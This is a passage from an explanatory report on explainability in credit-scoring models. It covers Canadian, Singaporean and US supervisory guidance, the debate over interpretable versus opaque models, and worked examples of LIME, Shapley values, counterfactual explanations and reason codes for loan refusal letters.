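OSFI expects an institution that retires a model to tell the people concerned, watch for effects on other systems, and keep the model and its documents for a set period. Their stated purpose is to serve as a benchmark or a fallback. A lender has a further reason to keep them, because an applicant may challenge a refusal after the model that produced it has been retired. A company that deleted its model during a dispute as long as CK's in Austria would struggle to show which procedure it "actually applied" to the person's data.

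The lender should keep more than the letters, because a letter shows what the lender told the applicant but not whether it was true. To check that, the lender needs the model, the explanation tool, the values it used for that applicant, and the software that ran them. If the tool uses random sampling, the lender should also keep the settings needed to repeat the run. Data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data, so the lender should keep these files for as long as people have to bring a challenge, and then delete them.

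A new model can also invalidate old advice, such as a letter telling an applicant to reduce their debts by £5,000. Munipalle agrees that running a retiring model alongside its replacement is an effective way to manage the transition. During that period, the lender could check how many people who had followed its advice would be refused under the new model. It could then honour the old targets for a time, or write to those applicants before they spend more money trying to meet them.

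### Singapore and the United States

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Digital Policy Alert notes that these include generative AI and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms should manage risks across the whole life cycle, in proportion to the risk. MAS plans to consult on further guidance for agents in 2027, according to Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026).

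MAS's draft from November 2025 was more explicit than E-23 about what should determine the level of explainability. According to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, firms would set the level according to the assessed risk, considering how far the final decision relies on AI and how much it affects customers or risk management. The draft had separate controls for monitoring AI after launch and for retiring it. Because MAS wanted controls to cover the entire life cycle, there is more reason than under E-23 to expect firms to keep checking explanations, though a firm could still monitor only accuracy.

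The draft did not count tools that follow only predefined rules as AI, so it would not have covered a lender that scored applicants with a hand-written formula. Under E-23, the same formula could be a model. This difference matters more for the applicant, who needs reasons in either case, than for the lender's own checks.

Firms in Singapore have longer to prepare. Digital Policy Alert gives 7 October 2027 as the date for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for those on life cycle controls, which included explainability in the draft. Firms can also use a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026, which a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped to develop. Its handbook gives detailed, practical guidance on putting a risk framework into effect, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*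 (2026).

American supervisors ask for less. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. On explainability, the new guidance mentions only "interpretability measures" and does not set out what a bank should do at each stage. It excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that a bank used to write refusal letters. Munipalle says that the principles in Canada's E-23, by contrast, do not vary with the type of algorithm.

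SR 26-2 is also not enforceable, so an American bank that never tested its explanations would face little risk from the guidance itself. Regulation B is a stronger reason to test them, because a refusal letter that names the wrong principal reason breaks that rule however the bank manages its models.

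## Choosing a model when performance and explainability pull apart

The lender's written requirement rules out any model whose reasons fail its tests, but more than one model may pass. Suppose the developers offer two that do. One is an additive score that a loan officer can read. The other is an opaque model that predicts defaults slightly better, but it needs a post hoc tool to produce the reasons for the lender's letters, and someone has to keep checking that tool. Readable models are less accurate for some kinds of data, but for loan applications the loss of accuracy is usually small, and the lender can measure it before choosing.

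### Where the idea came from

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known early case for a trade-off between prediction and interpretability in a 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of his field. One culture assumes that a fairly simple process generated the data and estimates its details, while the other treats the process as unknown and looks for the algorithm that predicts best. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), Breiman distinguished two aims, predicting outcomes and learning how inputs relate to them, and thought they often conflicted. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests, which combine many trees, F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

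In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart showing more accurate models as less explainable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart isn't based on data and that neither axis has units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018.

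*Psychological AI* criticises the chart for the same reason. It also cites a review of 97 forecasting studies, in which complex methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones. Forecasters often face conditions that change after they collect their data, so this figure may not carry over to credit scoring. But it is evidence against any general rule that complexity improves accuracy.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

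Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her first premise is that simple and complex algorithms often perform about equally on well-prepared structured data, meaning tables whose columns represent something clear, such as income or debts.

One of Rudin's examples is a 2018 competition in which the scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Her team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation. She reports that interpretable models did as well as the others on FICO's data, and her team's entry won a prize.

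Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. Because experts designed COMPAS by hand, this result does not show that three rules can match the best machine learning. However, Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning did no better than interpretable models at this task.

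Rudin's second premise is that comparing models on a fixed dataset is the wrong test. In practice, developers look at a model's results, correct the data and try again, and a readable model makes this easier. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data helped much more. A critic could reply that developers can also study an opaque model with post hoc tools, and that one project is weak evidence. Still, if a chart showed the predicted risk falling as debts rose, the lender's developers would know at once that something needed checking.

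The third premise explains why accurate, readable models might exist. For any dataset, many models may predict almost equally well. Rudin calls these the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman had used the name for the same phenomenon in his 2001 essay. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read.

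She presents this as a theory, and it has two limits. A readable model may exist that no one can find, because searching for the best simple model can be a very hard computing problem. There may also be several readable models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns. The lender might therefore have two readable scores that are equally accurate but give the same applicant different main reasons. Either letter would accurately describe the model behind it without establishing what causes people to default.

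Rudin also argues that people make more mistakes when using complicated models. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 8% of forms with eight entries. These percentages may overstate the difference, since an error in one of 130 factors may matter less than an error in one of eight, but the shorter form is much easier to check.

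Her remaining objection is that post hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. This claim is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation, because a letter can truthfully say that lower debts would have led to approval without reproducing the whole model.

*No silver bullet* argues that an explanation read straight off a readable model may include facts that made no difference to the decision. Suppose a decision tree declines an applicant on a branch that reads "under 30, low income, high debts", but also declines older people with the same income and debts. A letter listing all three conditions would wrongly suggest that the applicant's age mattered. Software can quickly remove the unnecessary conditions for a decision tree, so this is a reason to test the letters rather than to prefer an opaque model.

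### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case for readable models in a 2015 paper on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.86, well above the 0.77 of a simpler formula.

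The researchers had also trained a model made of readable rules on the same data. One rule was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real in the records, but only because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent these patients home. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, perhaps along with others that nobody had noticed, and decided against using it on patients.

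Caruana and colleagues later trained a modern additive model on pneumonia data. It learned the same pattern, but this time doctors could see it on a chart and correct it. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of interpretable methods in medicine, describes the case as one in which researchers favoured interpretability despite a loss of performance. That description fits the decision in the 1990s better than the later model, which predicted about as well as a random forest.

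The usual accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. It uses past patients left out of the training data, and those patients had received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule made the predictions more accurate. Patterns like this could account for part of an opaque model's accuracy advantage over a readable one.

The lender could make the same mistake. Suppose its officers used to approve self-employed applicants only if a relative guaranteed the loan, but never recorded the guarantee. Self-employed borrowers would look unusually safe in the data. A model trained on that data would approve more of them without requiring a guarantor.

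A readable model helps only if someone who knows the subject reads it and recognises the mistake. A post hoc tool might also have revealed the asthma pattern if an accurate one had been available. But the rules that exposed the danger came from a model that no hospital needed to use. The lender could likewise learn from building a readable model, even if it eventually chose the opaque one.

### How large the gap is on tables

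Additive models have improved a great deal since the 1990s. In older ones, predicted risk rises or falls with each input along a straight line. In newer ones, an algorithm learns a curve for each input and sometimes a joint effect for a pair of inputs. The lender's score might be f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(income, debts), where each f can be viewed as a chart. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular version.

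*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared the EBM with 15 other kinds of model on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. Of the four datasets below, three concern credit and one concerns whether drivers would accept a coupon. The figures are AUCs for the tuned models.

| What the models predict | Cases | Linear model | EBM | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious trouble repaying debts (GiveMeSomeCredit) | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
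| Default on a credit card | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Repayment of home equity credit (FICO's data) | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Acceptance of a coupon while driving | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

On the credit data, the EBM came within 0.004 of the best model. This means that, in 1,000 pairs of one person who defaulted and one who repaid, the best model would put at most about four more pairs in the right order. The linear model, an older kind of additive score, did noticeably worse, so a lender that tried only that would overestimate how much performance it must give up for a readable model.

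The gap was much larger for coupons, and also large in some tasks where the models predicted a quantity. The EBM's typical error was about 20% higher than the best model's for diamond prices and about 80% higher for the noise from an aircraft wing section. A likely reason, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is that additive models add up separate effects of one or two inputs at a time, so they lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together.

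Erickson and colleagues averaged several EBMs for each result, so a single model that the lender could read might do slightly worse. They also chose datasets that they could split randomly into training and test cases, but a lender trains on old loans and predicts new ones, which is harder.

Since then, opaque models have extended their lead in performance. The newest are foundation models for tables, which developers train in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. The lender would give such a model its past loans and a new application, and the model would predict the outcome without further training. The lender would have no fitted formula to read, and it would need to keep the exact set of past loans to reproduce a decision.

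*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives TabArena's rankings for 99 entries as Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, where a win here means a better result on a dataset. The leading foundation model scored 1,957, the opaque method LightGBM 1,410, the EBM 1,254 and the linear model 988. On these ratings, the EBM would lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to the leading foundation model on about 98%.

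The same rankings also include an estimate of how much error would fall if a model were replaced by the best method on each dataset, which matters because a model can win often by tiny margins. The average reduction is 21% for the EBM, 17% for LightGBM and 4% for the leader. Rudin's first premise therefore holds up fairly well against the opaque models of 2018 but less well against those of 2026. These averages cover all 51 datasets, and many of the larger gaps are outside lending, so the lender would still have to test a foundation model on its own loans.

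Other recent comparisons are more favourable to readable models. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model on 20 datasets and found them competitive with opaque ones. A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), found that the advantage neural networks once had on larger datasets with more inputs had faded in recent studies.

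*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. On 40 datasets, its accuracy fell less than LightGBM's when tested on whole regions of the data that had been left out of training. This matters to a lender whose applicants may change in a recession, although artificial gaps in old data only roughly imitate such a change. But the model includes a joint effect for every pair of inputs, so 20 inputs produce 190 joint effects, more than most people could sensibly read.

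The lender should also try more than one readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes such as default. Some of the methods that produce the simplest models took much longer to train.

### Images, speech and text

The gap is much harder to close for images, sound and text. A column in a loan file means something by itself, but a single pixel in a photograph does not. A pixel's contribution depends on thousands of others, and the same face can appear anywhere in the picture, so an additive score that gave each pixel a fixed effect would be useless. The meaning of a word likewise depends on the words around it. Deep networks do well on this kind of data because they learn intermediate patterns, such as edges and shapes in images, but nobody chose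 or named those patterns.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images, though she thinks developers can still build some interpretability into it. She describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. These networks were roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but may still not know why it matched them.

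High accuracy can mislead. Rudin mentions a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine and was not direct evidence about the patient's lungs. Such a network may do well in tests and then fail at a hospital with different equipment.

A lender can often use an opaque model only to extract information and leave the decision to an interpretable one. For example, it could use a deep network to read the income figure on a photographed payslip, show the figure to the applicant for correction, and then pass it to an interpretable scoring model. The applicant could check the figure without understanding how the network works.

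### Building a challenger

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU banks, addressed this choice in a 2023 report on machine learning in the models banks use to calculate their capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise the report as asking banks to balance performance against explainability by avoiding unnecessary complexity. They suggest that developers who choose a complex model over a simpler one should have to justify it by showing how much it outperforms challenger models (alternatives built for comparison) under widely varying conditions.

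Rudin proposed something similar for high-stakes decisions in general. Organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She also suggested a stricter rule that would ban black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well. The reporting rule would be easier to enforce, because a regulator would not have to decide what counts as equal performance.

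Either rule would fail if the developers built a poor challenger. A team that has spent six months on a neural network may spend only an afternoon on the alternative. The lender should give both models the same data and comparable effort, and preferably assign the challenger to people who want it to succeed. It should then test both on loans made after those in the training data. It should also run them under conditions that have not occurred, such as higher interest rates, and look for absurd results, since it has no real outcomes to compare against.

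The lender should compare the models' decisions as well as their AUCs. Suppose each model approves 50,000 loans, 47,500 of them to the same people. The number of defaults can differ only because of the 2,500 loans that each model approves and the other refuses. If 250 of these loans default under the readable model and 150 under the opaque one, the opaque model avoids 100 defaults. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 62 and 138. With a test one-fifth as large, the range would be roughly 16 to 184 a year, which may be too wide to justify a decision.

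The lender has no outcomes for applicants it refused, including any whom the opaque model would approve. It could collect some outcomes by approving a small random sample of applicants just above its 20% limit and counting the extra defaults as part of the cost of the test.

Developers should then study the cases where the models disagree. They might find that the opaque model approves people with high debts if they have held the same job for ten years. Adding this joint effect of debt and time in the job to the readable model could close much of the performance gap. The opaque model has to outperform this improved version of the readable model.

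### What a small gain is worth

Suppose 3.1% of the lender's 50,000 loans a year default when it uses the best readable model, and 2.9% when it uses the opaque one. The opaque model then results in 100 fewer defaults a year, which saves €600,000 at €6,000 per default. The extra checks on the model and its explanations cost €250,000 a year, so the lender is €350,000 better off.

| Fall in the default rate (percentage points) | Defaults avoided | Saving | After €250,000 of checks |
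|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | €600,000 | €350,000 gain |
| 0.1 | 50 | €300,000 | €50,000 gain |
| 0.083 | about 42 | about €250,000 | about zero |
| 0.05 | 25 | €150,000 | €100,000 loss |

The break-even point is about 42 defaults, or 0.083 percentage points. If the developers improved the readable model until the gap was only 0.05 points, the opaque one would leave the lender €100,000 a year worse off. The lender could reduce some of the €250,000 by cutting the checks, which would make the opaque model look better on paper but make faults harder to find.

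The sum leaves out most of what happens to applicants. If the lender declines 12,000 people a year and the post hoc tool gives 2% of them the wrong main reason, 240 people may spend time or money fixing the wrong thing. The lender's accounts don't show this unless those people complain or sue. The sum also omits applicants who were refused but would have repaid. It omits borrowers whom a better model spares from a loan they could not afford, and the benefit to them is a real argument for the opaque model.

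An average based on three good years would also leave out rare, large losses. A model that saves €350,000 in most years could lose far more in a recession if it has learned a pattern like the asthma rule.

This calculation is useful for choosing between models that already meet the legal minimum, but it does not release the lender from a legal duty. If a model's reasons are too unreliable for the letters the law requires, a saving of €600,000 does not make those letters lawful.

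### A waiver in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors let banks and insurers use complex models that do not fully meet supervisory explainability standards if their performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones. The shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and supervisors would consider the risk of the use. The proposal reflects the views of its four authors, not the policy of the Bank for International Settlements.

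In return, firms would accept extra safeguards. They would often test whether the model gives consistent outputs, sometimes using outside testers, and monitor the outputs continuously. Better control of data and more human oversight could partly make up for the missing explanation. Automatic circuit breakers would stop the model in extreme conditions. For uses that could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appeared.

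Models that determine how much capital a bank must hold would face tighter limits, because a mistake could leave the bank with too little capital to absorb its losses. Supervisors might allow complex models only for certain risks, or apply a higher output floor. The current floor, set by the international rules known as Basel III, prevents a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement is based, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. A higher floor for opaque models would limit the damage if they understated the risk, but it would also reduce the bank's incentive to use them.

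The case for a waiver is clearest in medicine. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and catches 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of measurements in ways nobody can fully follow and catches 85%. If both raise the same number of false alarms, refusing the second model means missing ten more arrests in every hundred. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite Dutch supervisors' observation that an unintuitive result from an AI model can be the better estimate.

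*Stop comparing spells* replies that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable model. That is a good reason to require a serious attempt at building one, but it does not settle which model to choose if the readable one still performs worse. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* leaves that choice to be made case by case. It compares complex models to X-ray machines, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because the machines can fail in ways the operator needs to control.

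The proposed safeguards also have a weakness, which the pneumonia network illustrates. It could have passed a consistency test by giving patients with asthma the same low risk every time. Monitoring would have found nothing wrong while doctors kept sending those patients to intensive care. A circuit breaker might have tripped only after hospitals had begun sending them home and some had died. The safeguards work well for detecting a model that becomes erratic or less accurate, but they can miss one that is consistently wrong for a reason only an explanation would reveal. Human oversight might have caught the error, provided the doctors could see what the network relied on.

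The terms of the waiver are also vague. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues set no figure for a significant improvement or a limited shortfall. *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on banking law from CDBF, advises caution about the idea of a limited shortfall. A bank that wants to use an opaque model will tend to judge the improvement large and the shortfall small. A waiver would be safer if the bank had to set both limits before testing, include the improved challenger in the comparison, and apply again after every major change.

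The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) gave insurers several options in a 2025 paper, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. They could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional models. They could also deploy a complex system with explanation tools, but should consider a simpler model if the risk is high or the tools are too limited. A system that cannot cope with unexpected conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person. If an insurer cannot achieve the explainability it wants, the IAIS, like Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, recommends adding and documenting other controls, including human oversight.

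Using the complex model only as a challenger would suit the lender well. The lender would base its decisions on the readable score and run the complex model in the background. In the earlier example, the two would give different results for 5,000 applicants a year. If an officer spent 15 minutes on each at €40 an hour, the reviews would cost €50,000. They would probably capture only part of the €600,000 saving, since officers would sometimes follow the wrong model. But if the reviews prevented 50 defaults, the lender would still gain €250,000 and could keep taking the reasons in most of its letters directly from the score.

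The officers would need their own reason to overrule the readable score. If they refused an applicant only because the opaque model had flagged the case, that model would in effect be making the decision, and a refusal letter based on the readable score would give the wrong reason.

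## Producing an explanation of a decision

Whichever model the lender chooses, someone has to turn the applicant's 30% result into reasons for the refusal. Each method of doing this explains a different aspect of the decision.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the FCA. Of the firms using AI, 81% had some method of explaining it, and more than half had three or more. The most common methods were feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). Feature importance ranks a model's inputs by their influence across all cases. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) describes one version, which shuffles the values of one input at random and measures how much the model's performance falls. This is a global explanation, so it cannot show why a lender refused a particular person.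 The survey doesn't show how often firms used any of these methods to explain a decision to a customer. Its figures are two years old, and the Bank's 2026 report of the same title covers a newer round.

### Reading a score or a tree

Suppose the lender's readable score has a pass mark of 30, and the applicant gets 10 points for income and 8 for debts. Staff can see exactly how the points add up to 18, but to say which fact counted most against the applicant, they must compare the points for each fact with someone else's.

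The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways for a lender that uses credit scoring to choose the reasons it gives for refusing credit. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It can also use another method that produces results substantially similar to either of these.

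Suppose all applicants average 23 points for income and 20 for debts. The applicant is 13 points behind on income and 12 behind on debts, so income is the main reason. Applicants who only just passed average 14 for income and 17 for debts. Compared with them, the applicant is 4 points behind on income and 9 behind on debts, so debts are the main reason. The commentary accepts both comparisons, so the lender could lawfully give either reason first.

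Traditional credit scores are easy to read partly because the points for one characteristic don't depend on the others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) explains that the points for a category depend on how common it is among people who defaulted, compared with people who repaid. Someone using 85% of their credit limit gets the same points for it whether they have fifteen years of perfect payments or a two-year record with recent missed ones. An opaque model can distinguish between these two people but has no list of points to read.

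With a decision tree, staff take the reasons from the applicant's branch, leaving out any condition that made no difference to the outcome.

### LIME

A developer can explain one prediction of an opaque model by building a small readable model that imitates it near that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called this method LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. For the declined applicant, it would work like this:

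1. The software makes several thousand copies of the application and changes the income, debts and other inputs at random.
2. The lender's model predicts the risk for each copy.
3. The software gives each copy a weight that depends on how closely it resembles the real application. A common formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real application and σ is a width that the user chooses. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02.
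4. The software fits a straight-line formula to the predictions, using only a few inputs and giving most influence to the copies with the highest weights.

LIME fits the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the original model f on the copies, given their weights π, and Ω penalises complexity in g. The result might be that the applicant's predicted risk rises by about two percentage points for each extra £1,000 of debt and falls by about one for each extra £1,000 of income.

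Explanations can help developers find faults that test accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right 94% of the time on test data. The explanation method LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

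LIME describes how the model responds to changes near the applicant, not how the applicant came to have a 30% risk. Suppose the applicant earns £19,000 and the model treats all incomes below £25,000 alike. Small changes in income then have no effect, so LIME may give income almost no weight, even if the low income accounts for much of the 30%. A larger σ would bring in copies with higher incomes and could change the explanation.

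Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no straight line that fits well if the model's predictions curve sharply even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling is another source of uncertainty.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. When they are used to explain a model's prediction, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average for a comparison group. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which unifies several earlier methods on this basis.

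Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debts, and the comparison group is a national sample of borrowers. Their average predicted risk is 10%, which is the starting figure when neither of the applicant's inputs is known. The software then gives everyone in the sample the applicant's income, leaves their debts unchanged and averages the predictions again, which gives 16%. Using the applicant's debts and everyone's own income gives 14%, and using both of the applicant's figures gives 30%.

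The effect of each input depends on which is added first. If income is added first, it raises the prediction by 6 percentage points (from 10% to 16%) and debts add the other 14. If debts are added first, they add 4 points and income adds 16. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over both orders, which is (6 + 16) ÷ 2 = 11 points for income and (4 + 14) ÷ 2 = 9 points for debts. Together they account for the full 20 points between 10% and 30%.

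A single order would not be enough, because the lender could make either input the main reason by choosing which one to start with. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) finds this fault in Saabas values, an older method that produces shares that add up correctly but does not average them over all the orders.

For any number of inputs n, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

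The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is what i adds to that average once the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two inputs in total.

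Lundberg and Lee justify this formula with three axioms:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting figure and the shares add up to the prediction (10 + 11 + 9 = 30).
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets no share.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its share does not fall.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses earlier results from game theory to prove that, among methods that divide a prediction into a sum of shares, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME also divides a prediction this way, but its usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

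The number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets. Software therefore usually works from a sample of them or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model, such as one made of many decision trees. Models of that kind include the most common type in the Bank of England's 2024 survey.

The shares are easy to misread as advice. The risk with the applicant's debts and other borrowers' incomes is 14%, which is 16 points lower than the applicant's risk, although income's share is only 11 points. The figures differ because low income adds 6 points by itself and high debts add 4, while the other 10 appear only when the two occur together. The formula splits those 10 points equally between income and debts, which the applicant cannot tell from the shares.

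### The same refusal against another group

Now suppose the lender replaces the national sample with its own approved customers. They earn somewhat less than borrowers nationally but owe much less.

| Comparison group | Neither input known | Income only | Debts only | Both | Income's share | Debts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers nationally | 10% | 16% | 14% | 30% | 11 points | 9 points |
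| Approved customers | 6% | 12% | 18% | 30% | 9 points | 15 points |

The main reason changes from income to debts, although the applicant, the model and the 30% are the same. Both answers are correct. The first explains why the applicant is 20 points riskier than a typical borrower in the country, and the second why they are 24 points riskier than the people the lender accepts. The axioms cannot determine which to use because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof assumes that somebody has already decided how to value the missing inputs.

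Someone refused a loan presumably wants to know how they differ from people who got one, which favours the second comparison. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) also takes its reference points from the accepted side. *Do not explain without context* (2021) warns that comparing a customer with the whole population can mislead, because it shows only why the customer's prediction differs from the average. An American lender would need to be more careful, because "all approved customers" is neither of the groups in the commentary on Regulation B. It could compare the applicant with people whose predicted risk was just under 20%.

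The main reason given for refusing credit can depend on which applicants the refused person is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They first compared each refused applicant with 50 people chosen at random from those who had only just passed. When they instead used the 50 just-passing applicants with the most similar records, the main reason changed in 32% of cases. It changed in only about 7% when they kept the comparison group and replaced the model with the true risks, which they knew from designing the simulation. The choice of group therefore mattered far more than the model's errors, although the percentages could differ for a real lender.

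In one extreme case, the applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had missed payments, so missed payments were the main reason when the applicant was compared with that group. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so the applicant's heavy borrowing became the main reason.

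A lender that picks the group after seeing the results could give each applicant the reason least likely to cause a complaint. The lender should therefore choose one group for all refusal letters in advance, and record who is in it, which dates it covers and why it suits the question.

The lender also has to choose several other settings, including how to fill in the missing inputs and which scale to use. The worked example filled in missing inputs with values from everyone in the group. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses values only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs, and they treat the simpler method as an approximation for when the inputs are unrelated. Many credit models work in log odds, a stretched version of probability, which changes the averages. The average of a 50% risk and a 98% risk is 74% when calculated in probabilities but about 88% when calculated in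 log odds.

The lender also needs a rule for linked inputs. If the file contains both total debts and monthly repayments, the 15 points might split into 8 and 7, which would put income first with 9. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this problem by treating a credit card's balance, limit and percentage used as one block, which also prevents the software from generating records in which the three figures contradict each other. The lender has to calculate the share for the whole block, because adding up the separate shares generally gives a different result. It must then decide which fact in the block to name in the letter.

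Even with all this settled, Shapley values explain only the model. They do not show that high debts cause people to default, or even that knowing about the debts gave the lender any new information. Sudjianto and Burakov note that heavy borrowing may add little information about default once a lender knows a person's payment history, even if the model gives it a large share.

### Finding the smallest change

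To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for the smallest change to the application that lowers the predicted risk to 20% or less. If x is the real application and x′ an altered one, it minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 20%.

Without further limits, the answer can be useless. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example in which someone with an income of £30,000 would have been offered a loan if they had earned £45,000. That may be true, but few people can get a 50% pay rise, so the lender should restrict the search to changes a person could make. Age and past missed payments would stay fixed, time in the current job could only increase, and income could rise by no more than, say, 10%. Linked inputs would have to change together, so lower debts would also mean lower monthly repayments.

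The lender also has to define "smallest", because £1,000 of debt, £1,000 of income and a year in a job are not comparable. A common solution is to divide each change by how much that input usually varies between applicants. If debts typically vary by £10,000 and income by £8,000, a £5,000 cut in debts scores 0.5 and a £4,500 rise in income scores 0.56, so the cut in debts counts as the smaller change. A measure based on how long people take to make each change might reverse the order.

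For the declined applicant, the 10% limit rules out the rise in income anyway. The software lowers the debts in steps of £500 and runs the model each time. At £13,500 the predicted risk is 20.7%, and at £13,000 it is 19.6%. The letter can therefore read: "We would have approved your application if your debts had been £13,000 instead of £18,000 and everything else had been the same."

This sentence doesn't show the applicant which factor contributed most or whether the lender's reasons were fair. It describes a past decision, so the lender should not present it as a promise about the next application.

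### Reason codes

Lenders usually explain decisions in letters using reason codes, standard phrases linked to a model's inputs. The software calculates how much each input contributed to the decision, discards any that counted in the applicant's favour, ranks the rest and prints the phrases for the top few. In the worked example, both comparison groups produce codes for income and debts, but in a different order. The choice of group therefore matters little if the letter gives both reasons, but it changes the stated reason if the letter gives only the top one.

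The commentary on Regulation B allows a reason as short as "length of residence", but the lender's own written requirement is that the reason also include the value the model used.

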